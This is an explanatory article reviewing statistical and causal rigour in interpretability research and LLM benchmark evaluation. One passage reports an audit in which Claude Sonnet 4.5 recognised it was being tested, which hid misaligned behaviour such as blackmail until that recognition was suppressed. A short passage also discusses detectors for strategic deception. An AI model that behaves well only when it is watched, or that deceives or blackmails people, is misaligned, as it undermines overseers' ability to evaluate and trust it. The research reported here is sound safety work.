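*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by three of the same researchers and Silviu Maniu, measured how severe the problem can be. The team trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

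They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in all. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

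As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The team also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

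These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because many of the explanations are similar. Two of those listed in the appendix differ only in the last of their five gates. In one, this gate outputs 1 whenever its first input is 0. In the other, its second input must also be 1. The two rules differ only if both inputs are 0, which never happens when the earlier gates work as described. Other pairs differ more, for example by putting the same step in different neurons.

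It is also uncertain how far the result extends to language models. The team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This network is still very different from a model trained on much of the web. The researchers accept this limit, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

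Researchers who only want to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need a unique explanation. In classical mechanics, for example, Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The choice matters more when the explanations lead to different predictions about new prompts, as with the two accounts of refusal that Mueller and colleagues contrast.

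### How much circuits vary

Researchers would notice non-identifiability more easily if they routinely repeated their searches. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated searches that used a common method for finding circuits, which scores every edge by its indirect effect and keeps those with the highest scores. They studied three tasks (completing names, matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, and the greater-than task) using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

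They treated the average effect of an edge over all relevant prompts as the estimand, and the average in a particular dataset as an estimate of it. To see how much the estimate depends on the sample, they used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search again on each one.

They measured the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, the index is 60/140, or 0.43. They also varied the wording of the prompts, the method used to corrupt them, and the rules for combining scores and selecting edges.

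The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Some of the variation came from differences between prompts. When the team calculated each edge's effect exactly for the name task in GPT-2 small, the effect differed greatly from one prompt to the next. Exact calculation takes too much computation for most studies, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. These approximations added noise. Selecting edges can then magnify small differences. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge that scores 0.101 in one sample and 0.099 in the next will appear only in the first circuit.

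An average over prompts can be reliable even when results differ greatly between prompts. Similarly, a drug's average effect can be measured well with enough patients, even if they respond very differently. The bootstrap is therefore the more informative part of the study, because it tests whether the final circuit is stable with the amount of data that researchers use. A developer who plans to monitor particular edges for signs of trouble needs to know whether those edges would appear again in a circuit found from different data.

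### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, too many for people to check by hand, so researchers often have one language model describe each feature and a second model test the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used one such test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A model sees text with certain words marked and judges, from the description alone, whether those words activate the feature. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

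The last author is Laurence Aitchison, who received the Manifund grant with Ivanova. The Bristol team trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
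- the same, but with the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input, left in place;
- a control in which every occurrence of a word received new random numbers, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For each autoencoder, the researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features. The control scored close to chance. In many settings, the untrained and randomised models scored about as well as the trained one. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. The autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy was often similar too.

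The features themselves differed between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature responded to one word or word fragment, or to many. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, most features still responded to only one word or a few, even in later layers. A feature that activates only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe and gets a high score, but it gives researchers little information about what the model has learned to compute.

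The paper's title has changed to reflect this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under its earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The current title attributes the problem to the metrics, which is the better-supported conclusion. Heap and colleagues note two studies in which random baselines did reveal a difference. In one, the same kind of score distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. In the other, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse, since most words are rare and a rare word is often meaningful by itself.

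### Randomised networks as a null model

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Méloux and colleagues propose using one in a formal test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many copies with randomised weights, and then checks whether the trained network's result stands out. A common way to calculate the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies).

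With 100 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

They tried this on probes that predict sentiment and parts of speech from BERT's activations. When they compared the trained network with random networks instead of with chance, many apparent findings disappeared and the remaining effects were considerably smaller, though some strong results remained.

They also repeated part of a well-known study of whether language models represent geography. They used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and compared the results with those from 20 copies that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in every later layer. The embeddings alone predicted location much better than chance, so much of the geographic information was present before the later layers. In the final layers, though,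 the trained model clearly outperformed the random copies, which is evidence that the later layers had also learned something about location.

Random weights may be too easy a comparison. A method that beats them shows that training made a difference, but the explanation can still be wrong. In the network with two copying nodes, a circuit containing only A would easily outperform circuits from random networks, yet it omits half the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues call the removal of dead-salmon results "a very low bar". A researcher can make the comparison harder by keeping the embeddings, as in the geography experiment, or by using a partly trained model. The comparison also depends on how the weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights on the same scale as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than the original untrained model did.

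The analogy with the salmon is also imperfect, because the dead fish could not take in the photographs, while a BERT with random weights does process the sentences. Random weights don't necessarily erase the differences between words, so "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe's success correctly shows that the activations contain this information, and the researcher is wrong only if they attribute it to training. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that autoencoders may be correctly describing the simple computation that a random network performs.

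An explanation that fails to beat a random network may still be correct, because the trained model may rely on information that a network with random weights would also preserve, such as which words are in the prompt.

Finally, a statistically significant difference can be small. In the geography experiment, the later layers of the trained model predicted only slightly better than the random copies, but the result was about 25 standard deviations above the copies' average because the copies differed so little from one another. The independence test for the greater-than circuit gave a p-value below 0.001, although the measured dependence was zero to three decimal places. A researcher who wants to judge how much of a model's geographic information comes from training needs the size of the difference between the trained and random networks, with an uncertainty interval.

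## The demand that causal claims state their assumptions

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that a method would have produced the same finding on any network. A result that survives the comparison may still have several causal explanations. Economists often face this problem because they can rarely run experiments. By convention, when they claim a causal effect in a paper, they name their identification strategy, which is the argument that leads from the data to the effect. They then list the argument's assumptions and test at least one of them.

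Suppose a state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour doesn't, and average employment per restaurant then goes from 20 to 21 in the first state and from 23 to 21 in the second. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, 1 − (−2), and attributes the resulting three jobs per restaurant to the wage rise. This assumes that employment in both states would have changed by the same amount without the wage rise. If the first state would have gained three jobs per restaurant relative to its neighbour anyway, the true effect is zero. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but an economist can check whether employment in the two states moved together in earlier years. The method also assumes that the wage rise didn't affect the neighbour, for example by drawing workers across the border.

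Economists conventionally state the assumptions behind their causal claims, so when they argue about whether those assumptions hold, they know which ones are in dispute. Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want the same convention for research that reverse-engineers neural networks. They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it and list the assumptions in a numbered section. They also ask authors to test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and to explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

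For the name circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, the stated assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway that matters, that patching doesn't activate normally dormant pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour in question.

### The audits of 10 and 30 papers

To show that researchers rarely do this, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes. One person coded each paper on four points. Two people then independently coded a larger set of 30 papers. The table gives the results for the ten papers and the coders' agreement on the 30. The number in brackets is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

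| Point coded | Ten papers | Agreement on the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit, 8 implicit, none with a stated basis | 80% (0.56) |
| Identification assumptions | No dedicated section in any; 6 partial discussions, 4 with nothing explicit | 57% (0.26) |
| Test of an assumption | None in full, 3 partial, 7 without | 77% (0.52) |
| Validation score used in place of assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% (0.43) |

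Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers has a section on identification assumptions. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and a few details such as the venue, so they couldn't check section headings. The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included searches of the main text. Lin and Liu chose those ten deliberately, and they acknowledge that the audit therefore can't show how common the omission is across the field.

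The count of papers that substitute a validation score for assumptions is also uncertain. It was 19 of 30 when Lin and Liu resolved coding disagreements strictly and 26 when they resolved them permissively. They argue that the coders' low agreement about assumptions strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code. But low agreement could also mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information to apply them.

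Some of the criticism is unfair to earlier work. Lin and Liu criticize Wang and colleagues for not addressing the problem of parallel pathways that Makelov's team raised, but by Lin and Liu's own account, Makelov's paper came out a year after Wang's.

They expect some researchers to object that interpretability is engineering, or that authors will fill the new sections with boilerplate. They reply to the first that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They accept that boilerplate is a risk, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a completed checklist.

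### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu sum up their complaint as "validation is not identification". A validation score measures how well an explanation did on a test. Identification requires a reason why only the right explanation, or one equivalent to it, would do that well.

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders, for example, by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations and how few features they need to do it. Some hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's "true features", a unique and complete list of concepts that cannot be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

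Leask and colleagues took each feature from an autoencoder with 1,536 features and added it to one with 768. If the smaller autoencoder already had a similar feature, its reconstruction usually got worse, because it then included the same information twice. If it had nothing similar, the reconstruction usually improved. They counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. One new feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all the new features reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%.

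Lin and Liu cite this work as showing that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. This is close to the 35% in an earlier forum post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, but both the post and the paper count 657 new features out of 1,536, which is 43%. The post calls the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, so the exact share matters less than the improvement in reconstruction.

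Larger autoencoders also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features and use two to represent a blue square. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one, which gives it a better sparsity score, although "blue square" is not a basic concept. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of one with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four simpler components on average. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into components for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The components accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

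The features an autoencoder finds are fairly stable at a given size. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other, which would be very unlikely if the directions were arbitrary. Lin and Liu therefore go too far when they conclude that the features are arbitrary "up to rotation" if no unique set exists. A researcher who picks another size will still get a different list, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

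### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to identify which of Pearl's levels (association, intervention or counterfactual) a claim belongs to, and to check that the evidence reaches that level. For example, adding a direction to a model's activations might make it refuse more often, but the direction might mix several concepts or work through a shortcut. To support the claim that the model has an internal variable for refusal, a researcher could show that the direction works on new kinds of prompts, changes little else, and interacts with the rest of the computation as a refusal variable should.

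They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, assigning each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. "Correlates with" is associational and "mediates" is interventional, while "encodes" and "the circuit" count as counterfactual because they can imply that a mechanism is necessary or unique. Of the 185 that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their evidence allowed. Most were one level too strong, but 23 were off by two, typically because researchers had trained a probe and then written that the model "encodes" a concept. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason.

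This result depends partly on how the study coded conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may simply mean the circuit that the authors found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose excess strength came only from such phrases, the rate fell to 47%. They also coded "may encode" at the same level as "encodes", so hedging didn't lower the score. Language models did the labelling. Labels from seven models agreed only moderately about the gaps, and the models may share biases from their training data. The researchers present the rate as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the papers and warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

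### What causal representation learning can guarantee

Researchers can word a claim carefully to keep it within the evidence, or they can use causal representation learning to try to establish when the evidence supports a stronger claim. Schölkopf and others set out this branch of machine learning in 2021. Researchers in the field assume that underlying variables, such as the sentiment and formality of a text, produce the data through an unknown process. They then try to find the conditions under which a method is certain to recover those variables, except for their order and scale.

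Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has separated the concepts in its data. Let s be a text's sentiment and f its formality. One autoencoder might encode the text as s and f, and another as s + f and s − f. Either pair determines the other, so both autoencoders reconstruct the data equally well, but only the first has a separate number for each concept.

More varied data can distinguish between the two autoencoders. Joshi and another group of co-authors developed sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The method favors descriptions in which few numbers change between the two texts. If some pairs differ only in sentiment and others only in formality, the first autoencoder changes one number for each pair and the second changes two, so the method selects s and f. But if sentiment and formality always rise or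 fall together by the same amount, the first autoencoder changes both s and f, while the second changes only s + f. The method then selects the mixture, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

The guarantee requires enough independent variation in the concepts, and a researcher can check the data for that before using the method. The guarantee covers only what the method recovers from the activations, so a researcher still has to intervene on the recovered sentiment variable to find out whether the model uses it. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) raises the possibility that the way training searches for a solution also shapes a model's representations, in which case a theory based only on the data would be incomplete.

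### Defining a concept before looking for it

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent concepts as directions. Researchers often assume this when they train probes or steer models, and Park, Choe and Veitch studied what it means. Veitch had already used causal reasoning to specify how a model should behave. His project description at the University of Chicago gives the example of a medical diagnosis that shouldn't change when someone edits the patient's zip code.

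*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) uses the pairs "good"/"bueno" and "bad"/"malo" for the change from English to Spanish. Subtracting the vectors in each pair and averaging the differences gives a direction for the concept.

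*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Park, Choe and Veitch separated three senses in which a concept may be linear, which people had confused: all its pairs differ in the same direction, a linear probe can measure it, or adding a direction to the activations changes it in the output. The third sense also requires that the change leave the probabilities of other concepts as they were, a condition that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls causal selectivity.

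The three ideas agree only if the researcher measures angles in the right way. A language model scores a possible next word by multiplying the word's vector by a vector for the context, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector would leave all scores unchanged but change the angles between directions. For example, the word directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. After the doubling they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular, since 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the model's outputs alone whether the two concepts are at right angles.

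Park, Choe and Veitch resolve this by choosing a measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate it from how the model's word vectors vary together. This measure lets researchers convert a direction found from word pairs into one for measuring or changing the concept in a context.

Because the definition was explicit, later researchers could identify its limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that it covers only two-valued concepts whose pairs consist of single tokens (words or word fragments). A pair may also fit more than one concept. For example, "good" and "bueno" differ in language, but "bueno" also has a masculine ending. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is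 a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### Reber's objection about variables

David Reber, who studied with Veitch, thinks much of this effort starts too late. Causal inference needs well-defined variables, and in his view a person has to choose them before any of its methods apply. If a researcher claims that an attention head makes a model truthful, no theorem can determine what "truthful" should mean. Each choice of variables allows some hypotheses and excludes others that the researcher may never consider. He argues that causal representation learning has the same problem, because researchers also choose its assumptions about the underlying variables.

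Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask whether obesity causes death. People can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, and each affects health differently, so researchers need to specify which intervention they mean.

Reber wants researchers to define each variable in ordinary language, have a language model apply the definition to texts, and check samples by hand. He also wants them to publish the labelling procedure so that others can dispute it. He had trouble isolating a variable in his own work with Veitch, which measured how an attribute such as politeness affects a reward model's score. They needed counterfactual pairs, so they asked a language model to change only that attribute in each text, but it changed other things too.

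Their solution was to rewrite each text twice. In an invented example, a polite but clumsy reply scores 10. Politeness adds 3 points, and the rewriter's smoother prose adds 2. A rude rewrite scores 10 − 3 + 2 = 9, so politeness appears to add only 1 point. A second rewrite, which makes the rude version polite again, scores 12. Both rewrites have the smoother prose, so the difference between them, 12 − 9 = 3, is the effect of politeness.

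People can apply the same published definition differently. Lin and Liu's two coders used the same written rules and still disagreed about assumptions in 13 of 30 papers. Evidence can also inform the choice of variables, as the diet experiments on total cholesterol showed.

### The pragmatic alternative

Neel Nanda and his colleagues doubt that interpretability needs this much theory. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 forum post, their team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge methods by proxy tasks, measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. They try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated ones only if these fail.

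Their main example is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers could show that the original tests were misleading without a full account of the model's computation.

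Even so, the 8% depends on an identification assumption, which is that the subtraction removes the model's recognition of the test without causing misbehaviour in some other way. If that assumption fails, the 8% doesn't indicate how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test. The Google DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty, and notes that several directions stopped the model from mentioning the test but did not lead to blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. An economist would want this assumption stated next to the 8%.

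The team also warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy. A detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from deep discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used.

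Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real problem. They regard this as a requirement for identification, whether or not researchers use the term. They cite a case that the Google DeepMind team also discusses, so readers can compare the two positions on the same claim.

The team had predicted that probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features would generalise better to unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, because an interpretable classifier should be more robust. When researchers tested the prediction, it was mostly false. Partly because of this result, the team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, though it still considers them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

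Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure to an identification problem. Suppose every harmful request in the training data contains swearing and no harmless request does. A feature for harm and a feature for swearing will predict the label equally well, and a probe that relies on swearing will fail on polite requests for a bomb recipe. This explanation suggests adding polite harmful requests and harmless requests with swearing to the training data, a remedy that researchers could not have inferred from the score on the original task.

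But an ordinary probe trained on the same requests has the same problem. The argument explains why either probe might fail, but not why the sparse autoencoder probe would do no better than the ordinary one. The claim was about which probe predicts better on new data, and the pragmatic test measured that directly. Joshi and colleagues write that identifiability makes such failures "predictable rather than surprising", but they explained this one after it happened. They acknowledge that testing their framework's predictions in advance is future work.

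## Error bars for benchmark scores

Researchers who judge interpretability methods by proxy tasks have to decide when one score is really higher than another. In a November 2024 paper from Anthropic on error bars, Miller treats this as a problem in experimental design and takes solutions from statistics and the social sciences.

Galleon's score on HumanEval could have come out differently for two reasons. Another draw of problems might have been easier, and Galleon might have answered the same problems differently on a second run, because language models choose their words partly at random. The variance of the score (its standard error squared) has a part for each:

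[Var(x) + E(σ²)] / n

Here n is the number of questions, x is the model's average score over many answers to a question, and σ² is the variance of the scores of its individual answers to that question. More questions reduce both parts, while more answers per question reduce only the second. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6 before division by n. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

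Researchers can also make a model less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Miller advises against doing this just to shrink the error bars. Suppose the questions in the same example are true-or-false. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance of success becomes 0 or 1. Its answers to each question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking each question again cannot reduce that.

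### Related questions and the Llama 3 intervals

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent, and on many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 maths problems translated into several languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in English will probably fail on it in French too.

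Social scientists handle such groups with clustered standard errors. The formula adds a term for every pair of different questions i and j in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on one question and s̄ is the average over all of them. If scores in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

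| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a ratio of 3.05 means DROP is only as precise as a test with about a ninth as many independent questions. RACE-H also groups its questions by passage, but the correction hardly changes its error, so researchers have to calculate the correction to know whether it matters for a given benchmark.

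Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was one of the few to include confidence intervals, but Miller found errors in them. The intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored that the questions come in groups. Others were too wide because Meta used the formula for right-or-wrong questions on answers that can earn partial credit. If every answer earned exactly half a mark, the scores would not vary, but that formula would give the same interval as if half the answers were right and half were wrong.

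### Comparing two models question by question

Galleon's 83.6% and Dreadnought's 86.7% on HumanEval have standard errors of 2.9 and 2.7 points. Both models answered the same problems, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores, and part of the luck cancels in the difference. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual problems, the standard error of the gap is

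√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Ignoring the pairing amounts to setting the correlation r to 0, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points. With r at 0.64, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points. The 95% interval for the 3.1-point gap then runs from Dreadnought trailing by 1.5 points to leading by 7.7. This interval is much narrower than the unpaired one but still includes zero, so neither analysis shows a difference.

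A correlation of 0.64 implies that only about 15 of the 164 problems were solved by just one model, roughly 10 by Dreadnought and 5 by Galleon. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

Pairing requires no extra testing, but readers cannot do it from two published scores. Developers would have to release their question-level results or, as Miller recommends, report the correlation and the error of the difference. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary for general readers, puts the correlation between leading models on popular benchmarks at 0.3 to 0.7. With a correlation of 0.3, the error in this example would be 3.3 points.

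Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested Miller's advice on more than 100,000 pairs of models. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a gap must reach about 11 points to be significant if the researcher uses one answer per question and does not pair the results by question. Pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Doing both helps so much because, once the results are paired, the randomness of the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Wang, who works at Meta, also criticised the Llama 3 report. Its unpaired intervals on coding tests extend about 7 points either side of each score, so by the report's own method a gap must exceed about 10 points to be significant, and many of its gaps are smaller than that.

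Researchers can work out before a test whether it is long enough. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the two models' difference on a single question and δ is the gap to detect. In the HumanEval example v is about 0.09, so detecting a real gap of 3.1 points would take about 750 problems. With 164, the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect is about 6.6 points. Miller works through a similar case that needs 969 questions to detect 3 points, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

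### The same questions or new ones

A model that always solves the same half of a test will score 50% on it every time, but its score on a new set of problems is still uncertain.

In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) treats performance on a benchmark's own problems and performance on new problems as two estimands that need different intervals. Ye cites a study of coding tests in which researchers ran each problem repeatedly and pooled all the attempts. The resulting interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

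Statisticians disagree about whether a comparison of two models should estimate their performance on a fixed set of questions or their underlying ability. Ye thinks the fixed set is the right target when both models take the same published benchmark. Wang thinks people nearly always care about underlying ability, except in cases such as a driving theory test whose questions are public. In safety work, either target could be right. A developer who has patched 50 known jailbreaks wants to know whether those 50 still work. Estimating how often the model will give dangerous help requires an interval for requests nobody has tried yet.

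### When the test is small

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve over repeated samples. The approximation can be poor when a test has few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that small tests are becoming more common because difficult, realistic questions are expensive to write. MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine learning competitions, and one popular mathematics exam has 15 problems.

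The approximation fails most obviously at the extremes. If a model answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0, which implies that the model could never make a mistake. The exact interval includes every true success rate that could plausibly have produced this result. A model with success rate p gets all 20 right with probability p²⁰, which drops below 2.5% once p is below 0.83, so the interval runs from 83% to 100%.

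The same calculation applies when a safety test finds no failures. If a model behaves well in all 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. Bringing that upper limit below 1% would take about 370 trials without a failure.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods more generally with simulations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of the test lengths of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time, and shorter tests did worse. The bootstrap also did badly. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, every resample is perfect too, so the interval has zero width.

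The two recommended replacements are the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible success rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates those probabilities using the results. The exact interval is safe but usually wider than necessary.

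| Method | 95% interval after 20 correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
| Exact | 83% to 100% |
| Wilson | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 84% to 99.9% |

In simulations for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the coverage of Wilson intervals for single scores was usually within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, though it fell to 89% in one extreme case with 11 questions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for AI agents that operate computers, where researchers may run each task only a few times.

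Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. They accept the central limit theorem for tests with thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. The choice hardly matters for Galleon's score of 83.6% on 164 problems, where the Wilson interval is 77.2% to 88.5% and Miller's is 77.9% to 89.3%.

The choice of method matters more for small tests that have related questions or compare two models on the same questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated these cases, only Bayesian methods that modelled the groups or pairs had the right coverage at every test length. The simulations favour these methods somewhat, because the true success rates came from the distribution the methods assume. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the standard ones. But Arawjo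 (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that Bowyer and colleagues' paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. One possible reason is that the method makes 10,000 random guesses at the answer and weights them by how well they fit, and fewer guesses fit well as data accumulate.

A better formula for the error bars on a single score, such as the Wilson interval, doesn't account for clustering. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, used Wilson intervals for trials that often shared a prompt and a game. Resampling whole groups of trials made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide.

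### A reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models can reason about school maths or have partly memorised the GSM8K benchmark. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most did worse on the variants. The researchers suggested that the models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data, and the paper received a lot of attention.

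In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, Ivanova and two colleagues re-examined the results. For each of the 25 models, they tested the null hypothesis that its success rate was the same on the originals and the variants. They found no significant difference for 21 models. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

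Many small declines can still be evidence of a general decline when taken together. The test for this used one model from each of seven families, because models from the same family are not independent evidence. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

A real decline could also simply reflect harder arithmetic. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and her colleagues estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower one small model's chance of getting the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point drop would account for most of the 5.9-point fall in the model's score, though the estimate comes from a single template.

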